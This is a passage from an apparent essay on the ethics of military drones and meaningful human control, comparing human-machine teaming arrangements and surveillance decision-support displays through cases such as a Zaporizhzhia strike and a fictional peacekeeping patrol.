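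An ethic of care that bases duties on relationships might encourage soldiers to protect a comrade however much this harms strangers, because soldiers are closest to each other. Tronto's version can resist this because it ties duties to need and to the power to help, and few people are more exposed to a soldier's power than those under the soldier's drone. But it gives no way to compare the comrade's need with that of a farmer under the drone, so a patrol also needs rules about rights and proportionality. Care can also become an excuse for watching people "for their own good", so their reaction to being watched has to count.

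### Permissible attacks and bad institutions

Character doesn't determine which attacks are permissible, since a kind and thoughtful officer can approve an unlawful strike because of a bad map, and a cruel one can approve a lawful strike. Some virtue ethicists answer that the right act is whatever a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. That helps little when two conscientious officers disagree, and it gives a court no clear standard to apply. Virtue ethicists would do better to concede the point and let rules set the outer limits, while character governs how people apply those rules and use their remaining discretion. Vallor says that neither rules of engagement nor advance commitments to human values will prevent disaster if nobody can apply them expertly.

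One of Enemark's proposed rules, which seems designed with character in mind, would allow armed drones only for protecting people facing an immediate threat of serious harm. He notes that operators often take pride in such strikes, which are easier to justify than killing someone who might become dangerous later. The rule would probably be too narrow for a full-scale war, where armies attack supply trucks and headquarters that pose no immediate threat.

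The value of moral skill is harder to judge if machines come to make fewer deadly mistakes than people. Vallor holds that losing the skill would be a loss even if civilians suffered no more direct harm, and she compares it to the loss of handicrafts. But civilians should not have to endure more wrongful strikes so that soldiers can practise their judgement, and she accepts that fewer civilian casualties would have to count in any assessment. Where machines are safer, moral skill matters mainly as a safeguard in case they fail, and an army can maintain that skill through training and through the decisions it still leaves to people.

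Critics also say that a virtuous operator can't repair a bad system. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that new technology is most likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do, rather than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. For example, an air force might have excellent operators and still lose the staff who used to check target lists. Practical wisdom is also of limited use to operators who haven't been told the reason for an attack, and who may not know what kind of act they are taking part in. When an American Reaper killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad in January 2020, the US government described the strike both as defence against coming attacks and as punishment for past ones. Enemark observes that it remains unclear what the operators understood themselves to be doing.

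Hovd is right about where the larger failures are likely to start, but the objection corrects virtue ethics more than it refutes it. Institutions also have habits, in what they reward, whom they promote and whether they investigate. People with good judgement build and reform institutions, and someone has to notice when the checks have gone. The objection does rule out one lazy use of virtue ethics, which is to blame a farmer's death on the drone operator's poor character when the army had bought untested software.

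### The people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone

One attack is weak evidence of anyone's settled character, and outsiders don't know what the launch crew knew. The crew may have received only a drone, a course and an order. A Russian soldier who refused could expect severe punishment, which reduces the blame for obeying but doesn't make it courageous.

The planners had more freedom. A prudent person tests an unfinished weapon where a failure will hurt nobody, and a just person doesn't expose strangers to the risk of the test. Unless the planners had a military reason that is not yet known, sending the drone to a petrol station in a city was neither prudent nor just. According to Meduza, Ukraine had already found similar wreckage before 6 July, so this was not a single lapse.

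Repetition forms character, and these crews repeatedly launched drones that sent back no pictures. They saw the same thing from the launch site whether a drone hit a tank, an empty wall or Tetiana Bubynets. Vallor's first premise requires feedback, which the weapon's design removed, so each launch could make the next one easier without teaching the crews anything. Ukraine's emergency service posted photographs of the aftermath on Facebook, so members of the unit who wanted to know what they had done could probably have found out. A commander who wanted them to take responsibility would have shown them the photographs.

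## Human-machine teaming and the ways to divide the work

Commanders who want crews to take responsibility must give them work that allows it, which depends on how an army divides tasks between people and machines. Human-machine teaming (HMT) means organising work so that people and machines share and coordinate tasks towards a common goal. Armed forces like the idea because they hope to gain the speed of software without giving up human judgement. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) uses the popular image of "centaur warfighting", which combines machine precision with human awareness of the situation.

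### Tools and teammates

A tool does exactly what people instruct it to do. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO count the drones that American crews flew remotely after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as tools in this sense (*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, 2023). They think a machine can be more like a teammate if it has some freedom in how it does its part and helps to manage the collaboration. Such a machine has to keep people informed, fit its actions to theirs, and take on or give up tasks as circumstances change.

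If fog blocked the camera of the peacekeeping patrol's unarmed drone while it was watching a road, a drone working as a tool would stay where the soldier put it and keep filming. A drone working as a teammate would descend until its camera worked again and report that the eastern end of the road was out of view, so that someone else could cover it.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman writes that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks people form teams with other people, and computers should support them. His disagreement with van Diggelen and colleagues is partly verbal, since they also want humans to make every moral decision, and a drone that adjusts to fog is useful whatever people call it. But the word "teammate" is misleading about responsibility, because a human teammate can refuse an unlawful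 order, explain a mistake and go to prison for a crime. A soldier who thinks of software as a colleague may assume that it has checked what a human colleague would have checked, or that it shares the blame. It is safer to use "teaming" to describe how people organise the work, not the status of the machine.

### Automation and control on separate scales

For decades, engineers ranked systems on a single scale of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version in 1978. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and each step up gives the computer more to do and the person less say. Shneiderman objects that this scale misleads designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes two scales, one for how much the machine does automatically and one for how much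 control the person has.

A phone camera combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control. It sets the exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture, decides when to take it and can tap the screen to correct the focus. A landmine has little of either, because its mechanism is simple and nobody can influence it once it is in the ground.

With two scales, designers can go wrong in two ways, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is a flight-control system in the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that suffered deadly crashes. The manual did not mention the system, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Over-control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple safeguard would prevent. A drone could avoid both faults if its software held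 the aircraft steady, followed the truck the pilot had chosen and blocked any attack near a marked hospital. The drone would then do more by itself while giving the pilot more control over what it hit.

Under time pressure, more automation again means less human control. Shneiderman accepts that airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and he rates them high on automation and low on human control. Much of warfare could move in that direction. Filler observes that speed increasingly appears necessary for survival rather than something to trade off against control, and warns that forces may field systems before they fully understand the systems' limits.

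If a weapon has half a second to act, more automation does mean less control during that half-second. The objection doesn't apply to the hours beforehand, when people decide where to put the weapon and when to switch it on. It also applies only when the enemy determines how quickly the weapon must act. The people who planned the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no need to hurry, because the station couldn't move.

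### Approval of each strike

Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish *real-time control*, which people exercise when a moral problem arises, from *prior control*, which they exercise beforehand. Real-time control can draw on current information but may leave too little time for thought, whereas prior control allows that time but relies on a forecast.

An arrangement that requires a person to approve each strike relies mainly on real-time control. Software finds a possible target and prepares the attack, and the person decides whether it goes ahead. They usually see a picture, a label and a location, and perhaps an estimate of civilian harm. The main advantage is that no strike happens without approval, so a broken link or a distracted operator does not lead to an attack.

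Human approval fails when the person has no real basis for refusing. A close-up of a truck does not show the school behind it, and the operator may not know that a wider view exists. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes "distributed agency" between humans and machines, which fits this case because the person chooses among options that the software has shaped. Diplomats have begun to discuss a worse case, called "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that the term covers people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy policy or to absorb blame, and who have little or no influence on the result.

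### Supervision with a veto

Software can also select targets and attack unless someone stops it. The supervisor might see the same picture as before, now with a countdown, but the strike goes ahead if they don't respond. If the countdown ends while the supervisor is turned away for ten seconds to answer a radio call, the weapon fires, whereas a weapon that needs approval would wait.

Human-machine teaming can go wrong, as it did when the Patriot air-defence system attacked two friendly aircraft in 2003. Enemark writes in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) that operators failed to override the system when it misidentified the aircraft, probably because they trusted it too much.

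A veto makes most sense where failing to fire is worse than firing by mistake, as when missiles are approaching a ship. It also suits machines with a narrow, well-defined task. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee note that more capable and interactive AI has challenged this model of human supervision, which is partly why researchers have turned to teaming. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that supervision leaves the person with the dull job of acting as a fail-safe.

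### Limits set before launch

Under prior control, planners decide before launch where and when a weapon may attack, which types of target it may select and what should make it stop. The software then selects and attacks targets within those limits. The planners may have maps, forecasts and recent photographs, but they may see nothing once the attack begins. Unless the weapon keeps a communications link, they cannot intervene after launch.

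Wood regards a weapon used in this way as an extension of its user's will. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) makes a related legal argument that relying on an autonomous weapon can meet an attacker's obligations under IHL in some situations, while others may require a great deal of direct human involvement. The duty to cancel an attack if circumstances change is the hardest to meet without a communications link, because the weapon can stop only in response to changes that somebody foresaw and its sensors can detect.

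These limits work best in simple surroundings. Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, can fire autonomously, but van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use this mode only in open waters against fast incoming missiles. Targets there are easy to identify, and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone.

How much the software has to interpret also matters. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose only carries out a human decision. A mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship has slightly more room for error. An uncrewed vessel ordered to attack anything it classifies as a threat partly determines what counts as one. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no clear boundary between these cases and that experts have to judge each one. Narrow limits did not help in Zaporizhzhia because they apparently enclosed a city petrol station.

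### Handing a task back

A machine can also do the routine work and hand the decision to a person when the situation becomes uncertain or morally sensitive. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that surveys an area at low altitude by itself until civilians appear. The operator then decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough search or send it higher to protect the civilians' privacy. In one version, the operator watches for such moments. In another, software recognises them and alerts the operator, who still decides.

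The person who takes over sees only what the machine sends with its alert, which may be one image and a question. If they have not followed the flight, they must work out what led to the alert. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a bad handover to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. If the car crashes, the driver becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

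The other failure is harder to notice, because software that reports high confidence when it is wrong does not hand the task back. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, and the enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Designers should therefore not make handovers depend on the machine's confidence alone. For example, they could require a handover whenever a person comes within a certain distance of the target, and have the weapon hold its fire until someone responds.

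### One person directing a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions. Its director gives orders to the whole group, such as to search a valley and stop at the river, and software determines where each drone goes. The director sees a map or a summary and can redirect or recall the swarm, but can seldom follow each drone.

Devitt suggests that planners break a swarm's decision-making into parts, test it at high speed in simulation and show commanders how much the results vary. This would help with the danger, described by Boardman and McNeish, that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the combination.

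For example, each drone in a swarm might be allowed to attack a military vehicle if the estimated civilian death toll is no more than one. If eight drones attacked eight vehicles in the same convoy, they could kill eight civilians while each stayed within its limit, and nobody would have judged whether destroying the convoy was worth those deaths. A limit on civilian harm therefore has to apply to the swarm's attack as a whole as well as to each drone.

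### Designing a team around moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues base their design method on the rule that people make all the moral decisions and machines may only carry them out. Designers work in repeated rounds of analysis, design and evaluation. They begin by writing scenarios, including some in which things go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and people who represent civilians then look for moments when values conflict. For instance, when a robot might search a house for terrorists, the residents' privacy conflicts with the safety of the neighbourhood.

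Designers then choose among *team design patterns*, reusable diagrams that show who does which task and when, with the moral tasks marked. In one pattern, a person decides before a flight that the drone must never fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. Another adds a human decision at the last moment. The researchers also include a pattern in which the machine makes moral decisions using a computer model of morality, but they note that this is controversial and that the technology was at an early stage.

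For the evaluation, they propose three measures:

- whether people feel in control;
- whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well;
- whether they judge afterwards that the team acted acceptably.

Using all three is sensible, because people can feel in control of a system that gives them no time to stop it.

The researchers tried out parts of the method with eight soldiers. In virtual reality, the soldiers walked on a treadmill through a fictional town where an explosion had hit a block of flats. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers thought control was important but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions, because this would add to their workload. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and they found it hard to be sure that one they could see was not hostile. At a workshop a week later,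 they said that robots should stay in a supporting role and that trust would take time to build and could be lost quickly. They also pointed out that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground might miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

The trial had eight participants and didn't compare patterns, so it can't show which one preserves control best. It was meant to reveal what the next design needed, and the researchers used the results to add requirements for fewer messages and for better information about where the robots were and what they were doing.

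The rule about moral decisions is hard to apply because van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy. Almost everything a surveillance drone does affects somebody's privacy, including how it angles its camera, so a literal reading would leave the machine very little to do. Designers must therefore choose which decisions matter enough to reserve for people, and that choice is itself a moral one. In a later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control*, van Diggelen (2025) acknowledges that it is still unclear how to turn the concept into requirements that engineers can verify.

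### Control over the life of a system

The NATO research group HFM-330 tried to write such requirements. Boardman and McNeish, of a British defence laboratory, drew on the group's four years of research. They begin with the limits of live supervision. An enemy may jam the link, the action may be too fast, there may be too many machines, or the information may be too complex for a person to process. In these cases, people must exercise control at other stages.

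The group describes these stages as a cycle. Law, policy and military culture influence design. Testing comes next, then training and mission planning, then the mission itself, and finally a debriefing that can lead to changes at any earlier stage. At each stage, the aim is to give people six things, all of them matters of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or beforehand;
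- time to decide and act;
- an understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system's current state;
- the ability to predict its behaviour.

One of the sample requirements that follow from this list states that a system shall give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. The square brackets mark a value that each project must fill in. The hardest question, how much time is sufficient, is therefore left to each project team to answer. If a team writes "20 seconds", testers can check with real operators whether that is enough.

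NATO released the group's final report on 14 January 2026 (GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, 2026). The report identifies 17 methods, from design guidelines to ways to measure situational awareness, and stresses that no single solution fits every system (Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*).

The life-cycle approach rightly directs attention to the people who buy and test a weapon. But it could let an army count many small contributions as control even when nobody can prevent a particular wrongful attack. Good testing, for example, cannot establish whether a particular petrol station is a lawful target on a given day. Test results also go out of date when engineers change the software, so Boardman and McNeish call for rapid retesting in the field.

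### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, in which a commander would record instructions and accepted responsibilities before a machine goes where nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which patients can sign to record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide.

The directive would be signed only after the commander had worked through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow each decision. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's and require the machine to keep records. Devitt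 argues that any justified use of an autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, but does not argue that these weapons are justified.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a farm. A pilot is to confirm the target through the camera, but jamming may cut the link on the way. The directive might say:

1. If the pilot has already confirmed the truck, the drone continues and uses terminal guidance to hit it.
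2. If the pilot has not confirmed it, the drone flies home.
3. The drone breaks off if its camera detects anyone near the truck.
4. It never searches for another target.

Now the link fails just after the pilot has confirmed the truck. The drone flies on, its camera detects nobody, and it attacks, killing a family sheltering in the barn next to the truck. With a working link, the pilot might have noticed a child's bicycle at the barn door and turned the drone away. The directive makes it clear who accepted this risk, which helps with tracing, but the drone could not respond to a reason that nobody had written into the directive.

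Jamming creates another difficulty because the enemy chooses when the link breaks. If a directive gave the drone more freedom after losing its link, an army that expected jamming would in effect have approved that freedom from the start. A sound directive would therefore never permit a wider range of targets after the link is lost. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no link, and a directive that described that flight honestly would have named the petrol station and given someone's reason for attacking it. An officer might have hesitated to sign that.

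Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence suggests that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients did not foresee. She replies that an army can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind. But when circumstances change, a drone just carries out its directive and can't interpret it sensibly, as doctors and relatives can.

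The comparison has a deeper flaw, because patients decide about their own bodies while a commander decides about other people's lives. To the objection that commanders risk less than patients do, Devitt replies that they still face legal responsibility and moral injury. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they do not give them the farm family's consent. A directive can make a decision to attack more disciplined and provide evidence of it, but it cannot justify the attack in the way a patient's refusal justifies withholding treatment.

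Record-keeping is also harder than the proposal suggests, because the machine is supposed to deliver its records once communication resumes, and a drone that explodes on its target will never reconnect.

### The loyal wingman

A *loyal wingman* is an armed drone that flies beside a crewed aircraft and takes instructions from its pilot. Air forces with shrinking fleets want such drones to scout, jam enemy signals, carry weapons or draw fire. Enemark reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, envisaged up to five for each fighter jet. The pilot would direct the drones rather than steer them, a role Kendall compared to that of a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. For example, the pilot might start by telling the drones to fly in a certain direction and search for certain kinds of object. The concept thus combines several arrangements, in which the pilot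 can set limits at the start, approve or veto actions during the fight, and take over a drone.

Enemark asks whether being close to the drones secures the pilot's control over them. His argument has four steps:

1. Signals over a short distance are harder to jam than satellite links between continents and arrive up to a few seconds sooner.
2. A nearby pilot therefore has a better chance of stopping an attack when, say, a civilian walks into the target area.
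3. Meaningful control also requires time and attention to check what the drone's software proposes.
4. A pilot in combat may have neither, so closeness is not enough.

Enemark imagines a drone that rapidly presents a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that the software has labelled an enemy. In the rush, the pilot may overlook the mistake. Enemark adds that large amounts of data can lead people to trust the software because they see no other way to keep up.

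The argument is convincing, but its last step depends on how much pilots can handle, which only experiments can establish. It also suggests that air forces may be comparing the wrong things. A remote crew with a slow link and no aircraft of its own to protect might control a drone better than a nearby pilot who is dodging a missile, because the crew has time to look and may notice more reasons to call off an attack.

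One conceivable remedy is to connect the pilot's brain directly to the drones through a *brain-computer interface*, which converts neural signals into computer code and back. Enemark rejects it for two reasons. An enemy who captured a pilot with an implant might regard the prisoner as a continuing threat and kill them. And a pilot who received the software's output directly in the brain might stop distinguishing it from their own judgement, so overriding it would no longer make sense to them. He cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such a soldier to a minotaur, a creature with a human body and a non-human head. Enemark acknowledges that this is speculation about a distant technology, but his second reason also applies to people using ordinary screens, who gain no control by responding faster if they do so by no longer judging for themselves.

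Enemark describes reports that helmet sensors in the Tempest, a fighter planned by Britain, Italy and Japan, could detect when the pilot was overwhelmed or unconscious, so that AI could take over. This is a good way to keep the jet in the air, but if the AI also took control of the weapons, it would remove human judgement just when nobody could check the software. The safe rule would be to let the AI fly the aircraft but not approve attacks.

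By December 2025, the US Air Force and the company Anduril had flown a drone wingman called Fury, according to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). A flight shows that the aircraft works, but it doesn't show that a pilot under fire can supervise its weapons.

Fury's designers want it to draw fire and extend the range of the pilot's sensors, which they expect to give the pilot extra seconds to decide whether to strike. Enemark fears the opposite. Both could be right, because a wingman that scouts ahead gives its pilot time, while one that proposes targets takes time away. The Lieber Institute links the extra seconds to the legal duty to take feasible precautions. If wingmen do give pilots more time, more checking becomes feasible, and an air force could not fairly use all of that time to attack more targets.

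### How the arrangements compare

The table applies when the people are trained and the machines are tested. It shows how far each arrangement lets moral reasons affect the attack (tracking), connects the attack to someone who understood what they were accountable for (tracing), and allows someone to stop it.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Good if the person has the time and information to refuse | Usually clear, though the approver may take the blame for other people's mistakes | Strong, since nothing happens without approval |
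| Supervision with a veto | Depends on the supervisor noticing a problem in time | Clearer for whoever chose this mode than for a supervisor with seconds to react | Brief, and lost if the link fails |
| Limits set before launch | Covers only reasons that planners foresaw and sensors can detect | Good if the planners knew the weapon's weaknesses | None after launch without a link |
| Handing a task back | Good when the software detects its own uncertainty, poor when it is confidently wrong | Doubtful if the person takes over too late | Good if the weapon waits for an answer |
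| One person directing a swarm | Weak if limits apply only to single drones | Possible if the director understands how the drones interact | Over the group, but seldom over one drone |
| Advance control directive | Like other limits set before launch, but careful planning may reveal more reasons | Strong if the commander who signed was well informed | None while the link is down |
| Loyal wingman | Depends on how much attention the pilot can spare | Possible if the pilot had suitable training and a real choice | Faster than over a satellite link, if the pilot is free to use it |

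## Surveillance drones and the decisions they feed

Approvals, vetoes and advance limits are ways to control machines that can strike, but most drones only carry out surveillance. On the peacekeeping patrol, software labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle in a drone's image, and a soldier shoots the farmer. The drone and the software supply only information. Whether soldiers need meaningful human control over such a drone depends on whether they are supposed to control the machine that applies force or the decision to apply it.

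### Whether the demand covers a drone that cannot shoot

The argument for including unarmed drones has four steps:

1. People should have meaningful human control over any decision to use lethal force.
2. Those who decide often know the target only through what sensors and software show them.
3. People who cannot check or question this information do not control the decision, even if they pull the trigger.
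4. Therefore, control over the decision requires control over how surveillance informs it.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe how the danger of decision support software differs from that of an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by decision support software harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only if they can recognise the mistake. Software that ranks targets also affects which ones its user looks at.

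Only the third step needs defending, because it implies that a person can make the final choice and still lack control. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, support it with press reports about Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to propose people in Gaza as targets. An anonymous source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. A person approved every strike, but this check could reveal very little about whether the man was a fighter. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want an "extended" form of meaningful human control, which requires that people be able to assess whether the software has perceived the scene correctly, weigh its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them and filter its advice.

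Critics can reply that this stretches the term too far for it to be useful. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* notes that people already apply it to self-driving cars and medicine. Blanchard and Bruun see a similar danger in adding decision support to talks about autonomous weapons. Diplomats would have to either consider only the few systems most like weapons or cover so many uses, from supply chains to forecasting conflicts, that the discussion became superficial. The term would also have no obvious limit, since maps, binoculars and informants contribute to lethal decisions too, and nobody demands meaningful human control over maps.

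The objection about maps is a good reason to require human control over the decision to use force, not over every object that informs it. An officer who relies on an unchecked map has less control over the attack, as does one who relies on a drone's label. On this view, a drone that only surveys flood damage doesn't need human control, but the patrol's drone does whenever a soldier might act on its pictures. Diplomats could still keep a weapons treaty narrow, because a ban needs a sharper boundary than a moral standard does.

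Whether equipment counts as an autonomous weapon system can depend on how an army sets it up. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which has one mode in which the operator decides whether to fire and another in which it fires by itself. Similarly, if an army connected an unarmed drone to a gun that automatically shot whatever the drone identified, the two together would be an autonomous weapon system.

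### Two soldiers and a drone

Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022) invented the peacekeeping patrol as a thought experiment in *Meaningful human control of drones*. They chose an unarmed drone partly because arguments about lethal robots quickly become polarised and obscure other moral questions. Their scenario does not include the farmer with the shovel, and nobody in it fires.

In a fictional state, separatist insurgents use terrorism against the population. The government asks the United Nations for support, and the Security Council authorises a group of countries to help restore security and justice. Two soldiers have to monitor an area. One leads, makes the decisions and talks to headquarters. The other operates a drone through a decision support system on a tablet.

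The drone flies mostly by itself. It plans a route to the places it has to survey, stays out of forbidden areas and circles a building to see it from several angles. If jamming cuts the link, it returns to its launch point before its power runs out. The tablet combines the drone's pictures with information from databases, and the operator adds their own observations and judgment.

The operator then sorts people into categories, such as "enemy troops, threat" or "non-combatants, unimportant". Steen and colleagues recognise that this can lead headquarters to investigate further and eventually to use force. The word "unimportant" therefore seems dangerous. It presumably means irrelevant to the mission, but an officer reading it later might take it as a judgement about how much the person's safety matters.

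Steen and colleagues apply the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control, to the operator. The operator must be able to foresee what may happen and be free to disagree with the software. Operators lack meaningful control if they follow the software unthinkingly, or if they steer every movement of the drone, because constant steering would leave the soldiers less time to judge what they see.

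### A score for flying high or low

One version of the drone uses utilitarian reasoning, a form of consequentialism. The software gives each option a score for three things:

- *t*, the safety of the mission's own troops, with a weight of 5;
- *p*, the local population's "hearts and minds", with a weight of 3;
- *r*, the drone's ability to return to base, with a weight of 1.

The utility of an option is the weighted sum:

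*u = 5t + 3p + 1r*

Flying high is acceptable for the troops (2), neutral for the population (0) and good for the drone's return (2). Flying low is equally acceptable for the troops (2), but it upsets the population (−2) and makes the return slightly harder (1). So:

- flying high: *u* = 5 · 2 + 3 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 12
- flying low: *u* = 5 · 2 + 3 · (−2) + 1 · 1 = 5

The drone flies high. With these scores, any positive weights would give the same result, because flying high is at least as good in every respect. The weight of 5 for the troops makes no difference, since both options are equally safe for them.

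The weights start to matter when the options have different advantages. Suppose flying low gives the soldiers a clearer view of possible ambushes, so *t* rises from 2 to 3 for that option while the other scores stay the same.

| Weights for *t*, *p* and *r* | Flying high | Flying low | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 12 | 10 | High |
| 8, 3, 1 | 18 | 19 | Low |
| 5, 1, 1 | 12 | 14 | Low |

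In general, the drone now flies low whenever the weight for *t* is greater than twice the weight for *p* plus the weight for *r*. The village is the same in every row. The drone starts flying low over people's homes because somebody decided that the troops mattered more or that the villagers' feelings mattered less. They may have decided this months earlier, and an operator who sees only the drone's altitude would not know.

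Steen and colleagues call the example a gross simplification. Real software would need to include many more factors and handle uncertainty. They want the weights to match the mission's rules of engagement and the values of both the soldiers' country and the local country, but these can conflict. Soldiers' parents and villagers would probably choose different weights, and the formula can't determine whose are right. But to use the formula, the mission has to write its priorities down, which makes them easier to challenge than unstated habits.

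### Four displays for the tablet

Steen and colleagues think it reasonable to let the drone choose its altitude, but they reserve morally important decisions for people. They sketch four displays to help with those decisions, each inspired by a different approach to ethics.

The utilitarian display shows gains and harms as coloured bars. In one example, the drone has found an object that it cannot classify. A small green bar shows a benefit to local civilians, and a large red bar shows a risk to the troops. The operator can change the area and period the estimate covers, from less than a kilometre and an hour to as much as 100 kilometres and 48 hours. An action that looks good nearby or in the short term may look bad over a larger area or a longer period.

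The bars don't show how the software arrived at them or which people would gain or suffer. They may also look more certain than they are. If the software cannot identify an object, it is unclear how it can determine that the object is dangerous, yet a frightened soldier will notice the red bar first. An officer who already wants to attack could also try each scope until one supports the attack. Steen and colleagues suggest showing levels of certainty, which would help with the false impression of certainty but would not prevent an officer from picking the scope that supports an attack.

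A display based on deontology lists duties and rights that may apply, and lets the operator contact a commander. It can remind a tired operator that the people on the screen have rights, and the exchange with the commander leaves a record for investigators. But a list can look complete when it isn't, and it doesn't show what to do when two duties conflict. The call may also give a decision more authority without making it better informed, if the commander knows less about the scene than the operator.

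The sketch shows how a legal reminder can mislead. It refers to Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which defines whom that treaty protects in wars between states and under occupation. But the scenario is a conflict within one state, where the key rule, as Steen and colleagues themselves note, is Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. That article protects people who take no part in the fighting, including soldiers who have laid down their arms or are wounded. A soldier who checked only whether the villagers met Article 4's definition might wrongly conclude that they had no protection.

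The display inspired by relational ethics, which is close to care ethics, shows people and relationships around a site. For a hospital, it might include the manager's name and photograph, and the fact that the hospital employs local people and distributes food and water. The operator can then see that damaging the hospital would also hurt many people outside it. However, the display can show only relationships that somebody has recorded, so it might include a clinic with a website but omit a midwife who works from her kitchen. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that fighters may pose as civilians, so a civilian profile could be false.

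The virtue-ethics display reminds operators of virtues that may be relevant, such as humility or compassion, and of someone who acted well in a similar situation. The example is a fictional "Lieutenant Jones" on a peace mission in 2018. A case that the operator has discussed in training could bring a whole way of thinking to mind at once. But the two situations may resemble each other only on the surface. If Jones was right to hold fire because the men in the field were farmers, this does not show that the men the operator is watching now are farmers. The choice of examples also matters, since an army that chose officers whose risky guesses turned out well would teach its soldiers to take similar risks.

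Steen and colleagues want soldiers to use all four approaches because each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. They leave open who would decide which approach takes priority, and whether anyone could use four at once during an operation. The displays seem better suited to briefings and debriefings, which Steen and colleagues also suggest, because soldiers on patrol may have only a few seconds when the word "rifle" appears on the tablet. In a briefing, they could look at the relationships around a village for an hour.

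### What researchers have tested

Steen and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had served on military missions, but they did not build the drone or the displays for this study, or have soldiers try them out. They describe the displays as illustrations that should not be implemented as they are. The study can show what a designer might consider, but not whether any display improves decisions.

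Researchers have since tested related ideas, though not these four displays. The same Dutch organisation, TNO, ran the trial in which eight soldiers imagined working with dog-shaped robots, but that trial did not compare ethical approaches. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), also at TNO, developed ways to measure subjective, normative and moral control, using an experiment in which people and software decided together which patients to treat first in a pandemic. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with software in simulated firefighting. Moral trust and meaningful human control were higher when the software was less autonomous.

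*Don't blame me (2026)* resembles the patrol more closely because its 274 participants oversaw a drone. They watched ten 40-second flight videos, each with a critical situation in which a sound signalled them to take over. The video then stopped and six possible actions appeared, some greyed out. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and participants whom the software had left with only one option felt less morally responsible for the crash.

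This finding is a warning for designers of displays that narrow a soldier's choices, although the participants needed no experience with drones and risked only an imaginary aircraft. They may also have been right to feel less responsible, since they had less control. A useful next test would show drone crews the same scenes with and without each of the four displays, include some wrong labels, and count how many the crews noticed.

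### Eight hours of video in Kabul

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance (2025)* recommends that a human remain the final and sole decision-maker. A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how little this can guarantee. American forces were evacuating people from the city's airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

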